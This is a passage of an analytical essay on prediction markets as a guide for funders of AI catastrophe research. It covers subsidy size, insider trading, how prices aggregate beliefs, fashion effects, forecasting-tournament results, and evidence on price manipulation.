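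In *Crowd Prediction Systems*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues found that Hanson's kind of market produced more accurate forecasts than an order book, especially on questions with little activity, where an order book works worst because there may be no offers to trade against. The choice of b still matters. With b at $100, the trader above would expect to make about $8, which won't pay for any research, and a careless bettor could move the price to 70 cents for $51.

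### Why rare events need larger subsidies

Most AI catastrophe contracts wouldn't start at 50 cents. If a trader moves the price from p to her own estimate q, her expected profit is:

b × [q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))]

This expected profit has the same form as b times the score that Srinivasan and colleagues use for questions nobody can settle. It is small when both p and q are small. With b at $10,000, a trader who correctly raises the price from 5% to 8% expects to make $81, and one who correctly raises it from 1% to 2% expects to make $39.

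The profit from research falls even faster. Suppose a $5,000 study is right 70% of the time, whether or not the event is going to happen. If the chance before the study was 50%, the result changes it to 70% or 30%. If the chance was 1%, a Yes result raises it only to 2.3%, because nearly all Yes results would be false alarms, and a No result lowers it to 0.4%.

In the table, the starting price is accurate and the trader who pays for the study is the first to use it.

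| Starting price | Expected profit from the study if b is $10,000 | b needed to repay $5,000 | Sponsor's maximum loss if the event happens | Sponsor's maximum loss if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50¢ | $823 | $61,000 | $42,000 | $42,000 |
| 10¢ | $302 | $166,000 | $382,000 | $17,000 |
| 1¢ | $34 | $1.5 million | $6.9 million | $15,000 |
| 0.1¢ | $3.39 | $14.8 million | $102 million | $15,000 |

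The sponsor's maximum loss if the event happens is b × ln(1/p), because traders can buy Yes at the low starting price. For the 1-cent contract, the sponsor must be able to cover a loss of $6.9 million to make a $5,000 study worth doing. Sempere's suggestion of $1 million of liquidity per question would be generous for an event with even odds. But with a maximum loss of $1 million on a 1% event, a trader who bought the study would earn only about $730 from it.

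The sponsor will probably never have to pay the $6.9 million. Its expected loss is at most about $84,000 for the 1% event, compared with $42,000 for the event with even odds. But the sponsor has to promise the full amount, and it would owe the money just after a catastrophe, when the funder would have urgent uses for it. Traders who doubted that the sponsor would pay wouldn't do the research.

Much of the $84,000 subsidy would also go to people who did no research. Trading on the study earns only $5,000, and most of the rest goes to whoever trades fastest when the outcome becomes obvious. The sponsor can save some of this by withdrawing the market maker before the deadline, but if an attack happens while the market is open, whoever hears of it first will still profit.

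Paying a biosecurity expert $5,000 for the same study would be cheaper. A market makes more sense when the sponsor doesn't know which expert to hire, or when the useful evidence is spread among people who each know a little. A market also makes people risk their own money on the quality of their work. But in Hanson's market, the second person to complete the same study earns nothing because the price has already moved, so someone who fears coming second may not start.

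### A proposal to subsidise AI markets

The economists Andrey Fradkin and Ezra Karger, who also worked on the method for unsettleable questions, have posted a proposal on Manifund, a crowdfunding site, to find out how much subsidy AI markets would need. They are asking for $250,000 for four months of preparation, and none of it would go towards subsidies. If the results were promising, they would seek funding for the markets themselves, at a total cost of roughly $10 million.

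During the four months, they would write contracts with rules for revised data and edge cases, and interview exchanges and professional market makers. They would also compare ways to spend a subsidy, such as funding an automated market maker like Hanson's, paying firms to keep the gap between buying and selling prices narrow on an ordinary exchange, or awarding prizes in stages to good forecasters.

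The planned contracts cover jobs, AI capabilities and AI adoption, not catastrophes. This is a sensible place to start because official statistics can settle many employment questions, and contract writers can choose thresholds that give each outcome a reasonable chance. Under the table's assumptions, $10 million would cover the maximum losses on more than 200 questions with even odds, but on only one question about an event with a 1% chance.

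Fradkin and Karger say the project could fail because of the law, a shortage of money or too few participants. They also consider that traders may be unable to build models that improve on existing forecasts. Discussions of subsidies easily overlook this problem, but subsidies can make research worth paying for only if there is useful information to find. Nobody has data on how often AI systems escape human control and cause millions of deaths, whereas labour economists have decades of data.

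### Traders inside AI companies

The people with the best information about some AI risks work for AI companies. They may see a model behave dangerously in a test, or learn of a break-in, well before anyone else. If a contract had covered the Medicare incident, an employee who knew about it could have bought Yes during the almost three months before the public heard, and the rising price would have alerted funders.

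Subsidies would make such trades very profitable. Suppose b is $10,000, a contract on a break-in stands at 5 cents, and an employee knows that the break-in has already happened. She can push the price to 95 cents and make about $29,400. A researcher who correctly raised the same price from 5 to 8 cents would expect to make $81.

Insiders already seem to trade on military secrets. Mitts and Ofir report in *From Iran to Taylor Swift* that six new Polymarket accounts made about $1.2 million on the American strike on Iran in February. One of them placed its first trade 71 minutes before the news broke, when the price implied a 17% chance. MEXC describes three accounts that made more than $630,000 by betting on the fate of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, hours before a secret American operation. In April, the CFTC accused a serving American soldier of insider trading through one of those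 three accounts.

These trades made the prices more accurate, but 71 minutes is far too little time for a funder to act. The researchers who studied Polymarket's informed minority flagged 1,950 accounts as possible insiders, with average profits of about $15,000. They concluded that this trading was too concentrated in isolated events to explain the exchange's overall accuracy. Akey and colleagues also think insider trading is unlikely to explain the success of the biggest winners.

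An employee of an AI company who trades on a secret test result may break her contract, and the CFTC's case suggests that she could also break the law. Kalshi bars people with inside information from trading its contract on research pauses, and Fradkin and Karger are considering whether to exclude employees of leading AI companies altogether. An employee who holds Yes contracts on an incident also has a reason to keep quiet about it until she has finished buying and, in the worst case, to let it happen.

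Insiders can also drive away other traders by widening the gap between buying and selling prices. In the earlier example, when informed traders placed one order in four, sellers charged 5.75 cents and buyers paid 4.25. If informed traders placed three orders in four, the prices would be 7.25 and 2.75 cents, tripling the gap. Hanson's market maker doesn't widen the gap, so the sponsor would bear the losses instead.

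A sponsor could set a rule cancelling every trade made after the event, once investigators establish its date. The employee who knew about a past break-in would then make nothing. But the funder would also lose the early warning from their trades, so the rule suits markets meant to reward research better than markets meant to uncover secrets.

AI companies could instead let their staff trade on an internal market and publish the prices. Google has an internal prediction market, which the Asterisk article's author created in 2020. With their employer's permission, staff could bet on whether a model will fail a safety test, and doing so would not breach confidentiality. The company would still choose the questions and could stop publishing whenever a price became embarrassing, so a funder would want an outside body to control the questions and the publication of prices.

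## Telling informed prices from fashionable ones

A subsidy can bring more traders to a contract on AI risk, but it can't guarantee that they are well informed. If most of them have read the same essays and repeat the same figure, the price will mainly reflect fashionable opinion. To tell whether that has happened, a funder first needs to know how a price averages traders' beliefs when they disagree.

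### What a price averages

Suppose five traders with $1 each put the chance of an event at 90%, 60%, 40%, 40% and 30%, an average of 52%. *Condorcet Markets* (Airiau, Dupuis and Grossi, 2023) shows that the price could be either 40 or 52 cents, depending on how the traders treat risk.

If five traders with $1 each care only about expected profit, they stake everything they have, and the price is 40 cents. At that price, the two traders most confident in Yes spend $2 on five Yes contracts, and the other three spend $3 on five No contracts at 60 cents each, so the numbers of Yes and No contracts match. The price is 52 cents if the traders instead follow the Kelly rule, which makes a bettor's wealth grow as fast as possible over many bets. A Kelly bettor who puts the chance at q, above the price p, stakes (q − p)/(1 − p) of her money on Yes. With $10,000, a belief of 8% and a price of 5 cents,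 she stakes about $316.

Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, derived a general formula for traders who stake everything:

price = share of the money held by people who think the event is more likely than the price

At a price of 2 cents, a dollar buys 50 Yes contracts but barely more than one No contract, so the numbers of Yes and No contracts match only if Yes buyers hold 2% of the money. The price therefore shows how the money divides between people whose beliefs are above and below 2%, but not how far their beliefs are from 2%. The average belief could be as high as 3.96%, if the Yes buyers are certain of the event and everyone else is just below 2%, or as low as 0.04%, if the Yes buyers are just above 2% and everyone else sees no chance.

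In *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006) replied that Manski had described a worst case. If traders follow the Kelly rule, the price equals their average belief, weighted by wealth. For traders with other degrees of caution, they calculated that the price is usually within about a percentage point of the average when beliefs span 10 points.

They also compared prices with what people believed. On the eve of the 2004 US presidential election, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost 55 cents, and polls found that about 62% of people thought he was the likelier winner. Under various assumptions about traders' caution and the spread of their beliefs, those two figures implied that people gave Bush, on average, a 54% to 59% chance of winning. In an American football contest where about 1,300 people entered probabilities for each game, average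 beliefs were also close to market prices.

Prediction market prices would be less reliable for AI catastrophes than for elections and football. Wolfers and Zitzewitz warn that prices are less reliable near zero or when traders' beliefs vary widely, and contracts on AI catastrophes would have both problems. An error of one percentage point hardly matters when the probability is 55%, but it is half of a 2% probability.

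Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) objects that supporters of markets claim that prices predict events well, not that they equal average beliefs. It adds that Manski doesn't offer a way to combine people's information that predicts better. This is a good defence of election markets, where researchers can compare prices with hundreds of outcomes. Nobody can do that for AI catastrophes, so a funder has to judge the price partly by whose beliefs went into it.

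### How settled bets change the weights

Weighting beliefs by wealth makes sense if accurate traders become richer. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock show in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* that this happens when everyone follows the Kelly rule. If a trader believes an event has probability q and the market price is p, each settled contract multiplies the trader's money by q/p if the event happens and by (1 − q)/(1 − p) if it doesn't.

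Suppose two traders start with equal money and trade a series of similar contracts. One always puts the chance of Yes at 12% and the other at 2.13%, so the first price is about 7 cents. If 20 contracts in a row settle as No, the trader with the lower estimate ends up with about eight times as much money as the other, and the price falls to 3.2 cents even though neither has changed their estimate.

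Beygelzimer and colleagues also give a limit on how badly such a market can do. They score each forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. If the best trader started with a share w of the money, the market's total score can't be worse than hers by more than ln(1/w). For a trader who started with 1%, the limit is about 4.6. Over 1,000 contracts, that is less than 0.005 per contract, but over one contract it allows the market's probability to be almost a hundred times lower than hers. A contract on a catastrophe by 2100 settles only once, so the initial distribution of money matters much more.

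A trader's confidence also affects how much she influences the price. If she moves her estimate partway towards the market price before betting, her influence depends on her wealth multiplied by the weight she gives her own view. Suppose a specialist puts the probability at 2% but gives her own view 20% weight, while an equally rich enthusiast puts it at 12% and ignores the market. The price is (0.2 × 2 + 1 × 12) / 1.2, or about 10.3 cents. Very confident people with a fashionable opinion can therefore outweigh better-informed people who have reasonable doubts.

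### How the choice of traders can reverse a ranking

A 2022 forecasting tournament provides beliefs to put into these formulas. From June to October that year, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Superforecasters have a record of accurate forecasts, mainly on short-run political and economic questions. Participants worked in teams, tried to persuade one another, and made their last updates a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

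The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humans within five years. The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. The AI forecasts come from Rose Hadshar's post with the Forecasting Research Institute, and the nuclear forecasts come from the institute's post on nuclear risk.

| Group | AI catastrophe | Nuclear catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.13% | 4% |
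| Specialists in that risk | 12% (30 people) | 8% (13 people) |

Suppose people with these beliefs traded contracts on both risks and followed the Kelly rule. If the nuclear contract stayed at 4 cents, the AI contract would overtake it once AI specialists held about 19% of the money. But nuclear specialists gave their own risk twice the superforecasters' figure, so they would push the nuclear price up too. If specialists hold the same share w of the money in each market, the prices are equal when

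2.13 + 9.87w = 4 + 4w

This gives a threshold share of about 32%, above which AI replaces nuclear war as the top-ranked risk. Experts in other fields also gave nuclear war a median of 8%, so the threshold would probably be similar if the same AI specialists traded both contracts. But if only nuclear specialists traded the nuclear contract, AI specialists would need about 59% of the money in the AI market to put AI first.

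The traders' attitude to risk matters as well. The next table compares Kelly bettors with Manski's traders, who stake everything they have.

| Specialists' share of the money | AI (Kelly) | Nuclear (Kelly) | AI (stake everything) | Nuclear (stake everything) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.1¢ | 4.4¢ | 10¢ | 8¢ |
| 20% | 4.1¢ | 4.8¢ | 12¢ | 8¢ |
| 40% | 6.1¢ | 5.6¢ | 12¢ | 8¢ |

When specialists hold 20% of the money, nuclear war has the highest price if the traders are Kelly bettors, but AI does if they are the bolder traders, even though beliefs are the same in both cases. The bolder specialists stake everything on Yes for AI at any price below 12 cents, and they have more than enough money to push the price that high. These calculations assume that everyone in a group holds the group's median belief, so the exact thresholds are illustrative.

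The tournament's participants didn't fund risks in order of probability either. When the institute asked them to divide an extra $10,000 among risks, both superforecasters and experts gave the largest share to AI. Superforecasters put nuclear risk first only when they had to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was spending money to prevent catastrophes. Hadshar suggests they may have considered AI underfunded at current levels of spending.

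### Whether the groups have converged

*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reports large disagreements and minimal convergence between the groups, despite months of argument during the tournament. The institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year series of surveys of AI experts, superforecasters and the public.

Newer results show more agreement on some questions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expects AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it arrives before 2100. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, based on a survey from May 19 to June 10, 2026, reports that both groups think AI is more likely than not to cause a major harmful event by 2050.

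Neither result shows that the gap between 2.13% and 12% has closed. People can agree on when AGI will arrive and still disagree about whether it will kill a tenth of humanity. Agreement also doesn't prove accuracy. The two groups may have moved closer because both watched AI improve quickly, or because each has been reading the other's forecasts.

### How fashion enters a price

Traders may agree because they have read the same things. Suppose each of 101 traders has evidence that points the right way 60% of the time, and each stakes everything they have. If their evidence is independent, the price is on the correct side of 50 cents about 98% of the time. If they all rely on one essay that is right 60% of the time, the price is on the correct side only 60% of the time, however many people trade. Airiau and colleagues assume independent evidence in their proofs, so the main reason to trust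 a large crowd no longer applies when traders follow fashion.

In most real crowds, traders' errors are partly correlated. If the errors of n equally good traders have a correlation of r, their average is as informative as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent traders. With a correlation of 0.3, 100 traders are as informative as about 3.26 independent ones, and 1,000 traders are as informative as 3.33. A funder would learn more from adding a few people with different sources than from adding 900 who read the same ones.

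The traders may also come from a single community. To score questions about distant years such as 2100, the tournament rewarded participants for closely predicting one another's forecasts. Superforecasters scored higher than experts, but they were better only at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups predicted the experts' forecasts about equally well. Hadshar suggests that superforecasters may have done well because they are a fairly small social group whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. So although people with higher scores tended to give lower estimates of risk, those estimates may not have been better.

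On an exchange, an outsider can profit from a community's shared mistake, but only if she hears about the contract. She also gains little from correcting a small error if the contract closes decades from now.

Distant deadlines also encourage traders to bet on the next price instead of the outcome. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) traces research on predicting other people's judgements back to John Maynard Keynes's beauty contest. Newspaper readers in that contest win a prize by picking the faces that other readers will pick, so their own taste hardly matters.

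Suppose a contract on an AI catastrophe by 2100 costs 4 cents, and a trader thinks the true chance is 1%. If she sells Yes, she has to lock up 96 cents for decades for an expected gain of 3 cents. But if she expects a film about a rogue AI to raise the price to 6 cents next month, she can buy Yes now and sell it then for a 50% profit. Her purchase would push the price further from her own estimate.

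### Yudkowsky's market on why AI might turn out well

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long argued that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, opened a Manifold market on why AI might turn out well, where traders bet play money on different explanations. A funder might hope to use the prices to choose between research programmes, since a high price on an explanation that relies on a particular safety technique would be a reason to fund work on that technique.

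Fashion could easily affect these prices. Most traders probably know the explanations from the same public debate about AI safety, and people who follow Yudkowsky are more likely than others to come across the market. The market can settle only after AI has turned out well, which could take decades.

Even after a good outcome, someone would have to decide why it happened. Two researchers could agree on every event and still disagree about whether a safety technique worked or the AI would have been harmless anyway. The person who opens a Manifold market normally settles it, so traders in Yudkowsky's market may be betting partly on which explanation he would find convincing.

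Because settlement is so far away, traders here can also bet on how the price will move next. Someone who thinks an explanation is overpriced might still buy it if a popular podcast is about to feature it, hoping to sell at a higher price.

A high price in this market is therefore better evidence that an explanation appeals to Manifold's users than that it is correct. This is inferred from how the market works, and it doesn't prove that any particular explanation is overpriced. A funder could still use the market as a list of ideas and ask specialists what evidence would support the explanations the funder hadn't considered.

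### Looking for fashion in price movements

A funder can test other contracts by studying how their prices move. Changes in an informed price should be hard to predict, because if everyone could see that a price was about to fall, traders would sell until it had fallen. Fashions often fade, so a rise driven by fashion may partly reverse. If contracts that rise by 3 cents in one month typically lose 1 cent of that gain in the next, the funder has a reason to discount each new jump by about a third.

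This test needs roughly 100 monthly price changes to distinguish a correlation of −0.2 between changes in consecutive months from no correlation. One contract would take more than eight years to provide them, so the funder would have to combine many contracts. The funder should also use the midpoint between the best buying and selling offers instead of the last traded price, which in a thin market jumps back and forth between those offers and looks like a series of reversals.

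The total amount of movement is informative too. If a price is always the best estimate from the available evidence, the squares of its changes from now until settlement should add up, on average, to

p × (1 − p)

where p is today's price in dollars. For a 5-cent contract, that is 0.0475. Suppose the price instead swings between 4 and 8 cents every week. Each swing adds 0.04², or 0.0016, so 30 weeks of swings add 0.048. That is more than an informed price would average over the contract's whole life. A single contract can exceed the average because the evidence really did change a lot, so this test also works better across many contracts.

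Neither calculation can detect a lasting fashion. If traders have put the probability at 12% for ten years because of one bad argument, the price will be steady.

The funder can also check whether large price moves follow relevant news. Someone who can't see the prices should keep a dated log of incidents, safety evaluations and new research, because it's easy to find an explanation for a jump after seeing it. If the log has entries on a fifth of days and the price makes 20 large moves in a year, about four of those moves would fall on days with entries by chance. Fifteen would suggest that traders respond to evidence, but five would be too close to chance to suggest much.

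But a move without public news could come from the best-informed trader in the market. An employee who bought Yes after learning of a secret break-in would produce this pattern, and so would someone trying to distort the price. The log also can't show whether traders overreacted to real news. For example, traders might push the price from 4 cents to 9 after a new safety evaluation that justified a rise only to 5.

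Another warning sign is that the prices of contracts on unrelated risks rise together. If contracts on AI, nuclear war and an asteroid impact all rise in the same week, a change in mood is more likely than separate discoveries about all three. A change in who is trading could also raise prices together. In the Kelly example, raising specialists' share of the money from 20% to 40% adds about 2 cents to the AI price and 0.8 cents to the nuclear price without any news about either risk.

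An asteroid contract is a useful comparison because a new AI model can't make an impact more likely. Contracts on biological misuse and cyberattacks are much less useful, since a more capable model might really increase both risks. A war between major powers could also raise the chances of both a nuclear exchange and an AI-assisted cyberattack. But a fashion for worrying about AI alone would leave the asteroid price unchanged.

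### Checking traders' records and outside forecasts

Some exchanges, such as Polymarket, make each account's trades public, so a funder can see which accounts hold a contract. If accounts that did well on settled AI questions mostly hold No, while newcomers hold Yes, the price of Yes may be too high. This inference applies the earlier finding about a skilled minority to a single contract.

A good forecasting record should be judged against a demanding baseline. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known outcomes. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to predict that current trends would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. A trader who always buys No on unlikely events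 can build an impressive record in the same way.

Skill on short-run questions may not help with distant ones. Participants' accuracy on the settled questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risk, so a funder couldn't use those scores to choose between the superforecasters' 2.13% and the AI specialists' 12%. Traders' track records are more useful for contracts on incidents in the next few months, because those contracts resemble the questions the traders were scored on.

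The funder can also compare prices on different sites. If a contract costs 6 cents on Polymarket while Metaculus gives the event 15%, the two sites may be using different rules or deadlines. If those match, at least one figure is wrong, but the gap doesn't show which. Matching prices don't always mean that two separate groups have reached the same conclusion, because traders who see a contract at 6 cents on one exchange and 9 cents on another can buy the cheaper one and sell the other until the prices meet.

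Forecasts from people who haven't seen the price provide a better check. Karger and colleagues propose randomly assigning highly accurate forecasters to separate teams and rewarding each team for predicting the other's median. The teams find out within days how close they came, even if the question is about an event decades away. They recommend treating the scores with caution and checking them against questions whose outcomes can be observed, because the scoring only encourages honest work if the rules prevent collusion and lazy guessing.

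A funder could ask a team of specialists and a team of generalists to forecast the same market contract. If both teams put the risk at about 3% while the contract trades at 10 cents, the funder has good reason to investigate the price. Even if the teams work separately, they can share a mistake, because their members may have already read the same papers.

The funder also has to check what the forecasters were predicting. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describe an error involving a survey question that defined its outcome by other people's judgements. The institute later revised the post and its report. A forecast that 30% of experts will believe something is different from a 30% chance that it is true, and a funder who confused the two could see a gap between the forecast and the market price where none existed.

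### When expert panels are wrong

A gap between a market and a panel can also mean that the panel is wrong. Both groups in the 2022 tournament badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave to results that AI systems later achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
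| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On average, superforecasters gave these results a 9.7% chance and experts gave them 24.6%. The four errors aren't independent, because faster progress in language models contributed to all of them. Still, the experts were much closer, which is a reason to be cautious about treating superforecasters as the neutral side when the two groups disagree about AI.

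Across the questions that had settled, however, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. A funder therefore can't correct a panel's forecasts by assuming that they always underestimate change.

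The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual forecast, but no more accurate than assuming that current trends would continue. A funder should therefore compare a market price with a panel's median forecast rather than with one prominent expert's.

Underestimating AI progress may also have lowered the forecasts of catastrophe. In the tournament, the superforecasters who later answered a follow-up survey had given a median 0.225% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100. When asked in the survey to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070, they gave a median of 1%. For the experts who answered, the two medians were 2% and 6%. By 2026, the median superforecaster expected AGI well before 2070, if it came this century. The surveys defined AGI differently, but the 2022 forecasts may well be lower than the same people would give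 today.

Markets have an advantage here because traders can change a price as soon as new evidence appears. The tournament's forecasts stopped on October 31, 2022, so a gap between them and a current price could just reflect four years of news. Before treating such a gap as a sign of fashion, a funder should ask the panel for new forecasts and compare them with the price on the same day.

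## Manipulating a price to attract funding

A market price can also differ from a panel's forecast because someone has paid to move it. If grants follow prices, anyone who already has a reason to overstate or play down a risk also has a reason to trade on it. A company that sells network security would want a high price on cyberattacks, while an AI company might want every price to be low, to discourage regulation. Because a funder compares risks, an applicant can also gain by lowering the price of a risk that competes for the same funding.

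People can interfere with a contract by trading to move its price, by pressuring whoever decides how it resolves, or by causing or preventing the event. Such trading distorts the price but doesn't change the outcome. Pressure can make the contract pay the wrong side. Someone who buys Yes and then causes the event makes the price more accurate, but only by causing the harm the funder wanted to prevent.

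### What it costs to move a price

Suppose a contract on a pandemic started with AI's help trades at 2 cents, and 2% is the right probability. The sponsor runs Hanson's market maker with b at $10,000. An applicant who wants the price at 10 cents has to buy 16,946 Yes contracts, which cost her

b × ln(0.98/0.90) = $852

If the true probability is 2%, those contracts are worth $339 on average, so she expects to lose $513. Anyone who knows 2% is right can expect to earn the same $513 by pushing the price back down.

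This is very little compared with a $1 million grant. If the higher price raises her chance of getting the grant by 10 percentage points, it is worth $100,000 to her, almost 200 times her expected loss. The loss grows in proportion to b, so a large enough market would make the attempt unprofitable:

| b | Cost of moving the price from 2¢ to 10¢ | Expected loss | Sponsor's maximum loss if the event happens |
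|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $852 | $513 | $39,000 |
| $1.95 million | $166,000 | $100,000 | $7.6 million |
| $19.5 million | $1.66 million | $1 million | $76 million |

If manipulating the price would raise her chance of a grant by 10 percentage points, it stops being profitable when b reaches about $1.95 million. If it would turn certain rejection into certain success, b has to reach about $19.5 million, and the sponsor would have to promise $76 million to protect a single $1 million grant.

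These figures apply only if she keeps her contracts until they settle. If nobody has corrected the price by the time the funder awards the grant, she can sell the contracts back to the market maker for the $852 she paid, and the manipulation costs her nothing. With contracts that are void unless the grant is made, she would also get her money back if the attempt failed.

Correcting the price takes much more money than distorting it. To bring it back from 10 cents to 2, a trader has to buy $16,094 of No contracts for an expected profit of $513, a return of about 3.2%. If bonds pay 4% and the contract closes in a year, she'll stop buying once the price falls to about 5.8 cents. If it closes in five years, she won't start, because with a 2% risk, No contracts return less than bonds at any price below 19.5 cents.

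Pushing a price down is harder. Suppose the right probability is 10% and an AI company wants to lower the price to 2 cents. The company has to put up $16,094 and expects to lose $843. A trader who notices can reverse the change for $852 and expects to almost double her money. A funder should therefore worry more about someone making an unlikely catastrophe look likely than about someone hiding a serious risk.

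### When manipulators make prices more accurate

Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, make a well-known argument that manipulators improve markets. They model a market where one trader wants the price to be close to a target that the other traders don't know. If the others expect her to push the price up by 3 points on average, they subtract 3 points, so her average bias has no effect. They can't subtract the unpredictable part of her trading. This makes her a kind of noise trader, whose losses pay other people to find out the truth.

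Suppose the price in the example jumps from 2 to 10 cents, and a trader can spend $200 to find out whether the jump reflects real evidence or manipulation. If it was manipulation, she makes $513 by reversing it. If half of all such jumps are manipulation, she expects to gain about $56, so she checks. If only one in ten is, she expects to lose about $149, so she doesn't check, and a manipulated price stands. A single attempt that nobody expects can therefore be more dangerous than frequent manipulation, which gives traders a reason to check.

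Hanson argues in *Rah Price Manipulators*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, that a manipulator who buys raises the price if everyone else's behaviour is fixed. But if other traders know that manipulators may be active, they do more research and trade more, so prices should be more accurate on average. He adds that the theory rests on assumptions and that the evidence doesn't cover every situation.

Some of those assumptions are doubtful for AI catastrophes. Traders must be able to discover the truth at a reasonable cost, but nobody can find out for $200 whether the chance of an engineered pandemic is 2% or 10%. Traders also need enough money to correct the price and a reason to leave it in the market. A funder that awards one large grant on one day needs the price to be right that day, and it may not be, even if prices become more accurate on average.

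Another limit is that manipulators can increase the damage that errors do even if they reduce the average error, as Hanson points out in his chapter of Hahn and Tetlock's *Information Markets* (2006). His example is terrorists who distort a price most when they are planning their largest attack. Similarly, an AI company might try hardest to suppress a price when its own tests have found something alarming. Hanson suggests writing contracts on the amount of harm as well as on whether an attack happens, so that they cover what the decision depends on.

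### Laboratory markets and a large bet on Romney

*Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) describes a 2006 laboratory test of manipulation by Hanson, Oprea and David Porter. Participants traded an asset that would turn out to have one of three values. Half knew one of the two wrong values and half knew the other, so together they had enough information to identify the right one. In some sessions, the experimenters paid certain traders a bonus that rose with the median price. The other traders knew that the bonus rewarded higher prices and allowed for it, and the manipulation failed.

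A later experiment added observers, whose position is closer to a funder's. In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues asked people who couldn't trade to forecast an asset's value from its price. Some traders, the manipulators, received a bonus for each observer who guessed a particular value, whether or not that value was right. They tried to move prices, but this didn't make the observers' forecasts less accurate.

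Deck and colleagues noticed that the manipulators in these experiments had to bear their own trading losses, which might have held them back. They therefore ran a market where manipulators had plenty of cash, knew the right answer and earned money only when observers bet on a wrong answer. These manipulators stopped the market from combining the traders' information and misled the observers. The design deliberately favoured them, and each version of the experiment ran for only one session, so the result shows that manipulation can work but not how often. However, an applicant who risks $513 for a $1 million grant looks more like these manipulators than those in the earlier experiments.

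The manipulators mainly affected the prices of completed trades. Offers not yet accepted remained informative, which is another reason for a funder to look at the best offers to buy and sell instead of the price of the last trade.

The best-known possible case of manipulation outside a laboratory comes from the 2012 US presidential election. Rothschild and Sethi (2015), in *Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure*, analysed every trade by 6,300 accounts in the presidential market on the now-closed exchange Intrade. LoGiurato (2013), in *A Single Trader Lost Millions Betting On Mitt Romney On Intrade*, reports that one trader placed about a third of the money bet on Romney in the last two weeks and lost between $4 million and $7 million.

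Rothschild and Sethi describe this as a sustained and "modestly successful" attempt at manipulation, though they found the market's forecasts accurate overall. In HuffPost's *One Trader Apparently Lost Millions Boosting Romney On Intrade*, they say that someone could manipulate this highly visible market for less than a primetime television commercial costs. They didn't know who the trader was, so he may simply have been very confident in Romney.

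Both sides of the argument can cite this case, because the trader lost a fortune and his candidate lost the election, but he still seems to have moved the price for a while. An election market can perform well overall even if its price is several points off for two weeks, but an error of that size would make a funder's comparison of a 2% risk with a 5% risk unreliable.

### Random trades in 817 markets

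Real manipulation attempts are hard to judge because nobody knows what the price would have been without them. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, solved this problem by making random trades themselves. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they divided 817 Manifold markets at random into three groups. They bought enough Yes to raise the price by 5 percentage points in one group, bought enough No to lower it by 5 points in another, and left the third alone as a control. No trade cost more than $2 worth of play money, which users could at the time turn into donations to charity.

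The researchers recorded prices every hour for 30 days, then once more after 60 days. Their trades were unrelated to the events, so a market that reflected only evidence should have returned to its old price.

| Time since the trade | Gap between the Yes and No groups | Share of the original gap that had faded |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points | — |
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
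| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

Most of the early fading happened in the first week. By day 60, 46 of the markets had settled, and a trade can't affect the final price of a settled market. Among the 771 still open, the gap was 5.9 points.

According to Rasooly and Rozzi, the effect persists partly because traders learn from the price. A trader who sees a contract at 55 cents may assume that other people know something she doesn't and raise her own estimate. In their simulation, 11 traders who don't learn in this way eventually reverse about 40% of a 5-point push. They are too cautious to bet enough to reverse the rest. With 61 such traders, 82% is reversed. If the traders instead adopt the market price as their own belief, they reverse none of it.

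The experiment's results fit this explanation reasonably well. The next table shows how much of the gap had faded after a week in different kinds of market. Except in the first row, it compares markets at or above the median with those below it.

| Type of market | Faded if yes, or above the median | Faded if no, or below the median | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus has the same question | 47% | 23% | 0.096 |
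| Volume in the last 24 hours | 51% | 19% | 0.041 |
| Total volume | 31% | 19% | 0.191 |
| Number of comments | 31% | 16% | 0.071 |
| Number of traders | 33% | 17% | 0.056 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two kinds of market were the same. Only the difference for recent volume meets the usual 5% standard, and the one for total volume is far from it. All five differences are in the direction the model predicts, but Rasooly and Rozzi didn't assign these features at random, so something else about the busier markets may have protected them. Even in the quarter of markets with the most traders, only 37% of the gap had faded after a week.

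The effect also appeared when Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment in 110 Manifold markets that used a currency convertible into dollars. They moved each price by 4 points, at an average cost of $15.72. The gap between the groups fell from 8 points to 4.6 in six days, somewhat faster than in the play-money markets, but the sample is too small to be sure of the difference.

### Which case an AI-risk market resembles

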